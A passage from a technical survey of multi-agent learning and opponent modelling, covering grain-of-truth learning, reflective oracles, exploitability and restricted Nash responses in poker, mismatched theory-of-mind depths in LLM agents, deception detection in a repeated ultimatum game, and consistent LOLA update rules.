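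Suppose player A in matching pennies earns 1.03 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, and player B does not know these exact values. A plays heads for certain if it expects B to play heads with probability above 1/2.03 (about 0.4926), and tails if the probability is below that. If B predicts well, B foresees A's choice and plays the opposite side, so A's forecast was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a perfectly rational player randomises only when it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails.

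That is very unlikely to happen. After ten rounds there are at most 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million, so A's beliefs can lead to at most that many different forecasts. The payoffs could be any of infinitely many real numbers, so the chance that one of these forecasts makes A exactly indifferent is zero. The same holds after any number of rounds.

This version of the argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead. They start from a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses all the actions. They change each payoff once, by a small random amount, and tell each player only its own payoffs. If the changes are small enough, it is certain for almost all payoffs that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to equilibrium. A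 player counts as having learned if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero, so occasional mistakes are allowed.

The failure may reduce a player's payoff only slightly. A player who flips a fair coin every round loses on average no more than the largest random change to a payoff. Average play can also match equilibrium even when neither player can predict the other's next move. The frequency counters, despite their growing runs, show heads about half the time in the long run.

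The argument also assumes perfect rationality. A player who accepts a nearly best reply can randomise whenever the two sides are almost equally good. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies such players, who keep a hypothesis about the others' strategies until recent play contradicts it.

### A set that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues answered the negative results by constructing a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy a computer program can follow, and also the best replies of Bayesian players who consider the whole set possible.

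The construction uses a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced in *Reflective Oracles*. Programs that try to predict each other by simulation may never finish, because A runs B, which runs A, and so on. A general procedure for predicting programs would also lead to a paradox, since someone could write a program that uses it to predict its own action and then does the opposite.

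A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if that program consults the same oracle. It avoids the paradox by answering at random when the probability in the question exactly equals the true one. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

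In matching pennies, players can ask the oracle which side is better. If the sides are equally good, the oracle answers at random and the player follows that answer. Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved its solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply a proof for known repeated games, showing that players converge to approximate equilibrium play. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

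Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the construction, which violates the purity condition because some of its strategies use the oracle to randomise in a way that no non-random strategy in the set can follow. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because payoffs cannot take arbitrary real values, and because the oracle affects the players' exact forecasts enough to make two actions equally attractive.

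All players must use the same reflective oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, so the ability to finish any ordinary calculation instantly would not give an agent one. A program can approximate some reflective oracles with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but its output doesn't show when they have settled.

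### Learning from a player who knows more

Observation can also fail because the other player has a reason to hide what it knows. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) considers two players who repeatedly play one game drawn at random from a known list. One player knows which game was drawn, while the other has only an unreliable hint. Each chooses an algorithm for the whole interaction, and the paper looks at equilibria, in which neither player gains by switching algorithms.

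Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, a natural target for shaping. It is the most a player could earn by committing to a strategy if the other player then responds as well as possible. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the informed player earns this value. But for some lists of games, no equilibrium gives the less informed player the average Stackelberg value it could have earned with full knowledge.

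The less informed player may still learn the game eventually. But if that player would then use the knowledge to earn its full Stackelberg value, the informed player would have done better with an algorithm that kept the other from learning. Suppose a seller sets a price every day and doesn't know whether a buyer values the product at 4 or at 10. If the price is 8, a buyer who values the product at 10 and thinks only of today will buy it, and the seller learns the buyer's value. If the same buyer plans ahead, they may refuse, giving up a gain of 2 today in the hope of paying 4 and gaining 6 on every later day. A seller who knows that buyers may do this learns much less from a refusal.

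Earlier research had found that uninformed players could learn enough to earn their Stackelberg value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference from their own negative result to the fact that at least one player in that research was not using the best algorithm against the other. Their negative result holds for some lists of games, but not all. If neither player knows the game for certain, the one with the worse hint can do better than the other, because it may be able to learn faster.

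### Reading the other's code

Conditions are most favourable to deep modelling when an agent can read its opponent's program and current parameters. It then knows the opponent's starting rule, depth, learning rate and internal weights, which it might never learn from observed moves. It can also run a copy of the program in situations that have never occurred, without provoking the real opponent. For example, it can find out how an unforgiving player would respond to a defection, or when an impostor will stop pretending. If the opponent is a learner, the agent can calculate how each change in its own behaviour would alter what the opponent learns.

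If only one side can read the other's code, its advantage may be enormous. With free computation, that side can simulate the opponent's entire future learning under each of its own possible plans and choose the best one. Higher-order LOLA looks only at the next learning step. This difference matters because Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents already had access to each other's exact parameters, yet second-order LOLA earned less against LOLA than plain LOLA did.

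Seeing the other's code still leaves some uncertainty. A learner's future behaviour also depends on what it will observe, including what third parties do, and its code doesn't contain that information. The code doesn't reveal future random choices either. If a program plays matching pennies by flipping a fair coin, an opponent that has read its code still can't beat it on average.

The regress returns when both agents can read each other's code. Wyeth and colleagues note that if each runs the other's program before choosing, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end. Faster computers don't help, because the calculation never finishes.

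A small amount of randomness can end the loop. Suppose that each program shows heads with probability 5% without looking at the other, and otherwise runs the other's program and reacts to the result. The chain then stops after 20 programs on average. In matching pennies, let a be the probability that the matching player shows heads and b the probability for its opponent. The matching player copies the simulated move and the opponent reverses it, so

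a = 0.05 + 0.95b

b = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − a).

The solution is a ≈ 0.526 and b ≈ 0.501. If neither agent can see the other's random draws, the coins match in 50.0% of rounds. Each agent can read all of the other's code and runs a long chain of nested simulations, but does no better than it would by flipping a coin.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same device helps a great deal. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability 5%, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its move. Every chain of simulations ends in cooperation, so both always cooperate and get −1. If one of them switched to a program that always defects, the other would defect 95% of the time and the defector would average −1.9, so neither has a reason to switch. The benefit arises because each agent can respond to the other's actual program, and the length of the chain doesn't affect the result.

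An agent facing an exact copy of itself knows that the copy reasons at the same depth, so the usual assumption that the opponent is one level shallower must be wrong. If both copies are in the same position, receive the same information and use no randomness, they make the same choice. The agent can predict this without a nested model. Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that closely related agents, such as the parts of a single mind, might also share a reflective oracle.

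Copies that keep learning from different experiences gradually become different agents. Unless they can keep reading each other's parameters, each must estimate how far the other has changed and can no longer reliably predict the other's behavior from its own program.

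## How much does it cost to act on a wrong model?

An agent that cannot read the other agent's program will nearly always act on a model that is wrong somewhere. It may lose almost nothing or its whole payoff. The loss depends largely on whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in predicting what the other agent will do.

### Small errors about behaviour

Suppose an opponent throws rock 40% of the time, paper 35% and scissors 25%, but the agent's model has 50%, 30% and 20%. Correcting the model requires moving 10 percentage points of probability from rock to the other two throws. The share that has to move, here 0.1, is the total variation distance between the two strategies, written ε.

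Let u(s, t) be the average payoff of the agent's strategy s against the true strategy t, and u(s, m) its payoff against the model m. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Replacing m with t changes the payoff of s by at most εR, because at worst the whole share ε moves from the agent's best outcome to its worst.

Now let b be the best response to the model and b* the best response to the truth. Then

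u(b*, t) ≤ u(b*, m) + εR ≤ u(b, m) + εR ≤ u(b, t) + 2εR.

The first and last steps swap the truth and the model, and each adds at most εR to the loss. The middle step holds because no strategy does better than b against the model. The agent therefore loses at most 2εR by responding to its model instead of the truth.

No smaller bound holds in every game. In matching pennies, where a player wins or loses one point, R is 2. Suppose the matching player believes that the opponent flips a fair coin, and happens to choose heads. If the opponent shows heads 40% of the time, ε is 0.1. Heads earns −0.2 on average and tails would have earned 0.2, so the loss is 0.4, which is exactly 2εR.

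Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, use a similar calculation to argue that even a full best response to a slightly wrong model does only slightly worse. They show that a fixed strategy's payoff changes only slightly if the probability of each opposing action changes only slightly. Their calculation compares one strategy's payoffs against two opponents. The argument above also compares the agent's payoff with what it could have earned from a correct model.

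In a long game, though, a model has to be nearly right about the whole strategy, not just each move. If the opponent has a 1% chance in each of 100 rounds of making a move that the model rules out, the distance between the modeled and actual strategies over the whole game is about 0.63. This error does little harm if no round affects later ones, but it can do a great deal if one unexpected move changes the rest of the game, as when a player responds to a single defection by defecting in every later round.

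### Small errors about depth

A model that is one step from the truth can also predict completely different behaviour. On the rock-paper-scissors ladder, where a player wins by being one level above its opponent, an agent that overestimates the opponent by one level loses, and an agent that underestimates it by one level draws. An error of three levels in either direction does not change the result.

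Players at neighbouring levels always make different throws, so the distance between the levels is 1, the largest possible. The 2εR bound then limits the loss to 4 points, but nobody can lose more than 2 in this game, so the bound is uninformative.

An agent that is unsure of its opponent's level can choose which mistake to risk. Ganzfried and Sun prove that the payoff against a probability distribution over strategies equals the payoff against the average strategy, so the agent doesn't have to settle on a single hypothesis. Suppose it thinks the opponent is at one of two neighbouring levels, the lower with probability q. Responding to the lower level wins if that is right and draws otherwise, for an average payoff of q. Responding to the higher level wins if that is right and loses otherwise, for an average payoff of (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. The agent should therefore assume the lower level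 unless the higher one is more than twice as likely.

Errors about depth do less damage when the opponent's play is less predictable. If a player at each level makes its usual throw half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, the distance between neighbouring levels falls to 0.25. The correct reply earns only 0.25, and overestimating by one level loses 0.25. The damage can also be partial in learning. Against a naive learner, second-order LOLA, which is one level too deep, earned less than plain LOLA but more than another naive learner did.

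### Language models with mismatched depths

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, measured how much such errors hurt performance when agents want to cooperate. They built agents of orders 0, 1 and 2 from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. In the simplest task, two agents choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so the maximum is 75. Every run starts just after a failure to coordinate. In one version the agents see their partner's last choice, and in another they see how often their partner has made each choice.

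The researchers also used Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen. The agents had to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it within 100 steps. Runs that failed count as 100 steps. The table gives averages over 30 runs, with a range where the result depended on which agent took which seat.

| Orders of the two agents | Points, last choice visible | Points, counts visible | Steps in Overcooked |
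|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 49–51 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16–22 | 95–99 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 84 |

Pairs one order apart, which Mu and colleagues call aligned, did far better than all the others. In the matrix game, two second-order agents did about as badly as two order-0 agents, which model nobody. In Overcooked, the second-order pair did better than the order-0 pair, which never finished, but took far longer than any aligned pair. Two navigation tasks gave similar results. In the easier one, aligned pairs reached their goals in about 6 steps, while the others took between 23 steps and the limit of 30.

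The pattern in the matrix game follows from having only two actions. Suppose both agents have just chosen A.

- An order-0 agent expects its partner to choose A again, so it switches to B.
- An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A.
- An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B.

Each additional order reverses the choice, so even-order agents switch, odd-order agents stay, and a pair succeeds if one order is odd and the other even. By this reasoning, an order-0 agent would coordinate as well with an order-3 partner as with an order-1 partner, although its model of either partner would be equally wrong. Once two agents have made different choices, both stay, whatever their order, which is why aligned pairs score in all 15 rounds.

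In the version with counts, failed pairs mostly kept alternating between A and B together. The counts then became nearly equal, and the language model's random variation sometimes produced different choices. Two order-1 agents never alternated, and scored nothing.

A mismatched pair does worse than it would without any model. An agent that repeats its choice after each success and flips a coin after each failure would fail about once on average before coordinating with any of these partners, and would score about 70. Compared with that agent, one that knows whether its partner's order is odd or even scores 5 points more in this game, and one that is confidently wrong scores 70 points less.

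Alignment mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third action and made the language model's choices more random. Agents still scored whenever their choices differed, so two agents choosing at random would average 50. With the last choice visible, pairs of orders 0 and 2 scored 64 to 66, while supposedly aligned pairs of orders 1 and 2 scored only 47 to 61. Both changes were made at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But with three actions, two replies succeed against any predicted move, so agents that predict each other correctly can still fail to settle on a stable arrangement.

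### Estimating the partner's order during play

Mu and colleagues' remedy is an agent that keeps three models of its partner, of orders 0, 1 and 2, instead of assuming a fixed order. It uses each model to predict the partner's next move, chooses one prediction and plays the best reply to it. It then checks all three predictions against the partner's actual move. Computer scientists call this an expert-advice problem, with each model as one expert. The researchers tried two standard algorithms for it.

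Follow-the-leader uses the expert that has made the fewest mistakes. It scored the full 75 with partners of order 0 or 2, even though it cannot tell those two orders apart in this game. With order-1 partners it scored 70 in every run, which is consistent with starting on the order-0 expert, failing once and then switching.

Hedge keeps a weight for each expert and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. Each time an expert predicts wrongly, Hedge multiplies that expert's weight by about 0.37. At the start, two of the three experts expect the partner to switch, so the agent has a two-in-three chance of replying correctly to an order-0 partner and a one-in-three chance with an order-1 partner. Calculating how the weights change in later rounds gives expected scores of about 73 and 70, respectively, and the measured scores agree.

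The random choice becomes important when two adaptive agents meet. Two follow-the-leader agents scored 0:

1. Both expect the other to switch, so both stay.
2. Having seen the other stay, both now trust the order-1 expert and expect the other to stay again. Both switch.
3. All three experts have now made one mistake, so both agents start again from the beginning.

Each agent learns from its mistakes, but its partner learns the same thing at the same time. Two Hedge agents scored 64 to 68 because their random picks eventually differed. In Overcooked, even two follow-the-leader agents finished in about 51 steps, probably because their choices there were less regular.

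Mu and colleagues also paired the adaptive agents in Overcooked with two partners that had no order, a greedy planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The adaptive agents mostly classified both as order 0. Averaged over all their partners, the adaptive agents finished in 48 to 49 steps, against 56 to 65 for agents of fixed order. But the reinforcement learning agent also averaged 49 steps, so estimating the partner's order was no better overall than ordinary training.

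Free computation would let such an agent consider many more depths. Hedge's guarantee limits its extra mistakes relative to the best expert, and this limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of experts. But the guarantee takes the partner's moves as given. It doesn't cover how the partner would have behaved if the agent had trusted a different expert, and the two follow-the-leader agents failed for that reason.

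### What a best response exposes

When agents share a goal, a wrong model leads to missed opportunities. When they compete, a rival can also exploit an agent's response to its model. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies shows heads 51% of the time. The best response is to show heads every round, which gains an average of 0.02 points per round. If the opponent notices, it can show tails every round and win a point each time. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 1 point per round, fifty times the expected gain.

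This is consistent with the 2εR bound, because that bound limits the loss against an opponent close to the model, while exploitability measures the loss against the worst-case opponent, who may be nothing like the model.

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) showed how badly best responses can fail in practice. They used seven programs that play two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. For each program, they built a model, typically from five million observed hands, and computed an approximate best response. They then tested each response against all seven programs and an eighth that played close to an equilibrium.

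One of the seven programs, A60, was so weak that it lost 2,170 millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand to the response designed for it. A player who folds every hand loses 750. Yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, because each had adapted to one opponent's habits in ways that even a poor player of another kind could exploit.

Their alternative was the restricted Nash response. The agent imagines an opponent who follows the model m with probability p, and otherwise plays c, the strategy that does the agent most harm. It looks for a strategy s such that

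s is a best response to the mixture p·m + (1 − p)·c, and c is the best counter to s.

The agent ignores the model and plays an equilibrium strategy when p = 0, and trusts the model completely and plays a best response to it when p = 1. For values in between, the agent allows for the model being wrong and assumes that the opponent will then play as harmfully as possible.

The table shows how well this worked against A60, and against the seven other programs if the agent had wrongly expected A60. The averages in the last column are calculated from Johanson and colleagues' published scores.

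| Strategy | Millibets per hand against A60 | Average against the seven others |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 51 |

We can calculate from these numbers how confident the agent needs to be in its model, assuming that the seven other opponents are equally likely whenever the model is wrong. The near-equilibrium program earns the most if the probability of facing A60 is below about 8%, the restricted response earns the most between 8% and 23%, and the full best response earns the most above that. For PsOpti4, a much stronger program that offers less to exploit, the full best response earns the most only if the probability of facing it is above about 80%. An agent therefore needs to be much more certain of its model to gain from fully exploiting a strong opponent than a very weak one.

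### Limiting the risk

No strategy earns more against the model than the restricted response s without being more exploitable. If s has exploitability E, it earns exactly E less than the equilibrium payoff against c. Any strategy with exploitability of E or less therefore earns at least as much as s against c. If it also earned more against the model, it would earn more against the mixture of the two, but s is already a best response to that mixture.

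The parameter p also ties the risk to the reward. Let G be what s gains over the equilibrium payoff if the model is right. An equilibrium strategy would earn at least the equilibrium payoff against the mixture, so s must do so as well:

pG − (1 − p)E ≥ 0, and therefore E ≤ G × p/(1 − p).

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) proved a bound of this form for large games, with extra terms for approximation errors. At p = 0.5, the agent never risks more than it stands to gain. In the paper's tests on a small poker game, the agent rarely risked as much as a tenth of what it stood to gain.

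Matching pennies shows the worst case. Suppose the model predicts that the opponent shows heads 60% of the time. If p is below 5/6, the imagined harmful opponent can show enough tails to cancel the bias, so the agent flips a fair coin and neither gains nor risks anything. Above 5/6 it can't, and the agent shows heads every time, gaining 0.2 at an exploitability of 1. At p = 5/6 the bound is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which equals the agent's exploitability. In poker, which has many more decisions, giving up a little gain usually removes most of the risk.

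Ganzfried and Sun argue that the restricted response is too cautious, and that an agent fairly confident in its model should prepare for opponents who differ slightly from the model, rather than for one who plays the perfect counter. Two of the poker programs, S1239 and S1399, provide a test because they came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, the best response to S1239 won 106 millibets per hand, the near-equilibrium program won 70, and the best response to S1399 won 75. The slightly wrong model therefore did no harm compared with equilibrium play, as Ganzfried and Sun would expect, but it lost most of the advantage of having a model. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 against S1239. Preparing for the worst opponent also protected the agent against a small error in its model, because it made the agent rely on weaknesses that both programs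 shared.

Some of the reasons Ganzfried and Sun list for why models fail can cause substantial errors. An opponent may improve, adapt to the agent, or play cautiously at first and become aggressive once the agent has adjusted. An error about depth can also be substantial, because a different depth can change every move the opponent makes. An opponent deeper than the agent expects may well play close to the perfect counter.

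### Checking the response instead of the model

In practice, the agent has to build its model while it plays. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) tested how much it can safely gain by doing so. They used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, in which a computer can calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly. Twelve of their 24 opponents played an equilibrium strategy apart from one or two glaring blunders. The other twelve deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision.

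Even with a perfect model of the opponent, a best response can be highly exploitable in this game. When Li and Huang gave the agent the exact strategy of several opponents, the most exploitable best response was the one to the opponent closest to equilibrium. It could lose 3.01 chips per hand. Against such an opponent, most actions earn nearly the same, but a best response commits fully to one action at every decision for a tiny advantage, much as in the 51% coin example.

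Their method, which they call confidence-scheduled restricted responses, works in four steps:

1. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation.
2. It treats a habit as real only when a confidence interval lies clearly outside the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model for several values of p.
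4. It calculates the exact exploitability of each response, and plays one only if the result is within a fixed budget, here 0.15 chips per hand.

The table gives the average gain over equilibrium play near the end of 800 hands, and the highest exploitability of any strategy that each method played.

| Method | Gain in chips per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
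| Best response to the estimated model on half the hands, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p always 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response, p adjusted within the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The adjusted method earned about a fifth of what perfect knowledge would have earned. It gained slightly less than playing a best response half the time, but with less than a tenth of the risk. Its advantage over a constant p of 0.5 was small. However, a constant p carries no guarantee, and in a further test a value of 0.7 would have exceeded the budget.

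The fourth step doesn't use the model, so an error in the model can reduce the gain but cannot push the expected loss beyond the budget. Li and Huang tested this with an opponent that played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best counter. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a budget.

Free computation would help with this kind of safety. Li and Huang can check exploitability exactly only because Leduc is small, but an agent with unlimited computing power could do so in any finite zero-sum game with known rules. The agent would still need data to find something to exploit. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% needs about a thousand observations, and 800 hands provided only 40 to 155 observations of each kind of situation. In a separate comparison, the method found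 a usable response against only one of the twelve slightly deviating opponents after 800 hands, and against seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, but in a situation so rare that the method gained nothing from them in 800 hands.

An agent can also limit the risk by keeping track of what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and staking no more than that amount. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) attributes this idea to earlier work by Ganzfried and Sandholm.

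All these methods need a safe strategy to fall back on. In a two-player zero-sum game, this can be an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. In Mu and colleagues' matrix game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees very little. An agent that always chooses A is playing its part of an equilibrium, but it scores nothing if its partner also chooses A.

### The cost of modelling too shallowly

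An agent that stays at a low level avoids overestimating others, but it can lose a lot if the other agent is deeper. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) studied this in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, using a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

The receiver is a level-1 agent that considers three kinds of level-0 sender. One makes random offers. The other two keep as much as they can but raise their offers after a refusal, up to a limit. (Alon and colleagues number the levels from −1, so their labels are one lower.) If the sender responds to refusals, the receiver turns down low offers until they improve. It accepts any offer from a random sender, because refusing wouldn't affect later offers.

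A level-2 sender can simulate this reasoning. It starts with a fairly generous offer, which a greedy level-0 sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so the low offers don't rule out a random sender, and the receiver keeps accepting them. In the simulations, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

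The receiver's model is misspecified because its hypotheses don't include a sender that models the receiver. The receiver could add such senders, but if its list stops at any finite level, an opponent could still reason one level higher.

Alon and colleagues' defence only requires the receiver to notice that none of its hypotheses fits, not to understand the deception. The receiver simulates each kind of sender it knows and makes two comparisons. First, it uses a file-compression program to check whether the real offers are about as varied as the simulated ones, since a repetitive sequence compresses more than a random one. Second, it checks whether its total earnings lie in the range it would expect from that kind of sender. If every hypothesis fails, it abandons its model and refuses all further offers.

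Refusing hurts both players, so the defence works mainly as a threat. The level-2 sender knows about the threat and changes its behaviour in advance. It still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and pay the receiver roughly what a random sender would, which narrows the gap between the two players' incomes. At most settings, the greedier of the two deceptive senders found the game no longer worth playing. A sender that didn't know about the threat would not be deterred, and both players would lose money once the receiver carried it out.

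A sender that isn't deceiving the receiver can also trigger the defence. Twelve random offers are sometimes low or repetitive by chance, and a sensitive receiver then stops trading. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the stricter settings noticeably lowered the receiver's earnings from genuinely random senders. A false alarm does less harm in a zero-sum game, because the agent can switch to an equilibrium strategy and give up only its extra gains.

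Adding levels of opponent modelling instead of an alarm carries a similar danger. In related simulations by Alon, Schulz and colleagues (*Between prudence and paranoia*), deep agents were reasonably sceptical when their depth suited the opponent, but agents that were too sophisticated for their opponents became paranoid and lost both trust and reward.

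## Can two agents avoid the regress by requiring their models to agree?

Any finite depth can be too shallow or too deep for the opponent. Two learners might try to avoid choosing a depth by finding a consistent pair of update rules, meaning that each rule is the correct response to the other. Working out a further level would then return the same two rules.

In a game where each player does best by naming half of the other's number, both players can approach zero by adding levels, or they can notice that zero is the only number equal to half of itself and name it straight away. If each does best by naming double the other's number, adding levels moves their answers further from zero, but zero is still equal to double itself. Agents may therefore find a consistent pair even where adding levels never settles on an answer.

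### Two equations in place of the levels

Willi and colleagues wrote this condition down for learners that shape each other. Let f₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the step that agent 1 takes when the policies stand at θ₁ and θ₂, and f₂(θ₁, θ₂) the step of agent 2. The pair is consistent if, at all policies,

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −α ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂).

The first line is a LOLA step that uses agent 2's actual rule instead of assuming a naive step. As in LOLA, the gradient is also taken through agent 2's step, so the equation includes shaping. The unknowns are two functions, and each must satisfy the equations at every pair of policies.

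In the toy game where agent 1 loses xy and agent 2 gains it, the only linear solution gives agent 1 the step

f₁ = −α(y + 2αx)/(1 + 2α²).

At x = y = 1 and α = 0.1 this is about −0.1176, the value that the higher orders of LOLA approach. When α exceeds about 0.7, those orders no longer settle on a value, but the formula still holds. Willi and colleagues prove that two agents using the consistent pair always converge to the resting point at zero, and do so faster for larger α. At α = 1, each update cuts their squared distance from zero to two-ninths of its previous value, while LOLA doubles it.

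If higher-order LOLA converges, its limit is a consistent pair of rules. Let Φ again be the operation that turns the pair of rules at one order into the pair at the next, so that a pair is consistent if Φ returns it unchanged. Suppose the pair at order n, hⁿ, approaches a limit h as n grows. Then hⁿ⁺¹ also approaches h. But hⁿ⁺¹ is Φ(hⁿ), which approaches Φ(h), so h equals Φ(h) and is consistent. This argument holds only if the slopes of the steps converge as well as the steps themselves, because a LOLA agent responds to both.

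Willi and colleagues' method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), tries to solve the equations directly, without computing each order of LOLA in turn. It represents f₁ and f₂ by two small neural networks, each of which takes both agents' policies as input and returns a step. Training samples random pairs of policies and adjusts the networks to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of each equation. Once this difference stops shrinking, the agents use the fixed networks to update their policies in the game. Unlike higher-order LOLA, COLA never needs more than second derivatives, because the networks replace all the lower orders.

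### Why competitive gradient descent is not the answer

An earlier algorithm seemed to offer the same solution without any training. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, replaced the game near the current policies with a simpler one that keeps the interaction between the two agents' moves and penalises long steps. Both agents then move to the equilibrium of the simpler game. Their steps Δ₁ and Δ₂ solve

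Δ₁ = −α(∇₁L₁ + M₁Δ₂)

Δ₂ = −α(∇₂L₂ + M₂Δ₁),

where M₁ measures how a move by agent 2 changes agent 1's gradient, and M₂ does the same for agent 2.

Repeatedly substituting one equation into the other produces a sequence that, like LOLA's, starts from an opponent that does not move. Schäfer and Anandkumar wrote that this expansion would recover higher-order LOLA. If so, solving the two equations would directly give the limit of higher-order LOLA.

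Willi and colleagues prove that it does not. In these equations agent 1 responds to agent 2's step, but takes no account of how its own policy changes that step. The ladder is therefore one of prediction without shaping. In the Tandem game it is the recursion hⁿ⁺¹ = 2α(1 − s − hⁿ) from earlier, and its solution is

h = 2α(1 − s)/(1 + 2α).

Riders who use this rule come to rest at s = 1, on the stable fixed points. But the rule is not the right response to itself once shaping is taken into account. At s = 1 and α = 0.1, a rider who follows it stays put, while a rider who knew that the other used it, and allowed for its own influence, would push forwards by 0.033.

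### Two consistent rules for the same tandem

The consistent rules for the Tandem game follow from the recursion for higher-order LOLA. If both riders use the same rule h = a + bs, and the next order has to return it unchanged, then

b = −2α(1 + b)² and a = 2α(1 − (1 + b)a).

Writing c for 1 + b turns the first equation into

2αc² + c − 1 = 0.

This also means that c(1 + 2αc) = 1, so the second equation gives a = 2αc. The rule is therefore

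h = 2αc(1 − cs), with c = (−1 ± √(1 + 8α))/(4α).

There are two roots, and both give consistent rules. At α = 1, the root c = ½ gives the rule 1 − s/2, and the root c = −1 gives −2 − 2s. So a rider who knows the game perfectly and requires consistency still doesn't know which rule to use.

Since both riders take the step h, each update multiplies the distance of s from its resting value by 2c − 1. For the positive root, this factor lies between −1 and 1 at every look-ahead rate, so play always settles. For the negative root, it is below −1, so play swings more and more widely unless it starts exactly at rest. If one rider uses the positive root and the other uses the negative root, play also diverges at every look-ahead rate, even though both riders have solved the consistency equations correctly.

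The positive root does not lead to the stable fixed points, although it is the natural choice. Play stops changing where cs = 1, so s = 1/c, which is above 1 for any positive α. The riders' average loss is s² − s, and dividing the equation for c by c² shows that this equals 2α at that point. The table gives the average loss for riders who use the exact form of LOLA, the consistent rule with the positive root, or competitive gradient descent.

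| Look-ahead rate | LOLA | Consistent rule | Competitive gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 17.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | does not settle | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | does not settle | 2 | 0 |

(Letcher and colleagues' slightly higher figure of 4/9 for LOLA at 0.1 comes from an approximate version.) Consistency reduces LOLA's damage and prevents divergence, but the riders would do even better if they stopped trying to shape each other.

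At α = 1 the riders rest at s = 2. If they share the work equally, each has x = y = 1 and a loss of 2, compared with 0 at the symmetric point of s = 1. Either rider could lower its loss by easing off if the other held still. But rider 2 follows the rule 1 − s/2, so if rider 1 eased off by 0.1, rider 2 would push forwards by 0.05 and undo half of the improvement. Rider 1 would also lose the benefit of pedalling forwards, and the two effects cancel. Each rider's correct model of the other's next step therefore keeps both at the higher loss.

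Researchers had blamed LOLA's inconsistent assumptions for its failure to preserve stable fixed points. Willi and colleagues rule out that explanation by proving that no consistent linear rule for this game, symmetric or not, preserves more than one of the stable fixed points. They conclude that shaping remains "arrogant" even when the models agree.

### What COLA learned

COLA's networks found almost perfectly consistent rules in the Tandem game, with an inconsistency of around 10⁻¹⁴ even at α = 1. The riders also settled at α = 1, which only the positive root allows. The networks' rules were less consistent in other games. The table compares their inconsistency with that of fourth-order LOLA, using the same measure as before.

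| Game | Look-ahead rate | Fourth-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 10 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| Ultimatum | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Chicken | 0.1 | 73 | 0.70 |
| Chicken | 1 | 46,637 | 0.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.03 | 0.00000009 | 0.16 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 381 | 1.06 |

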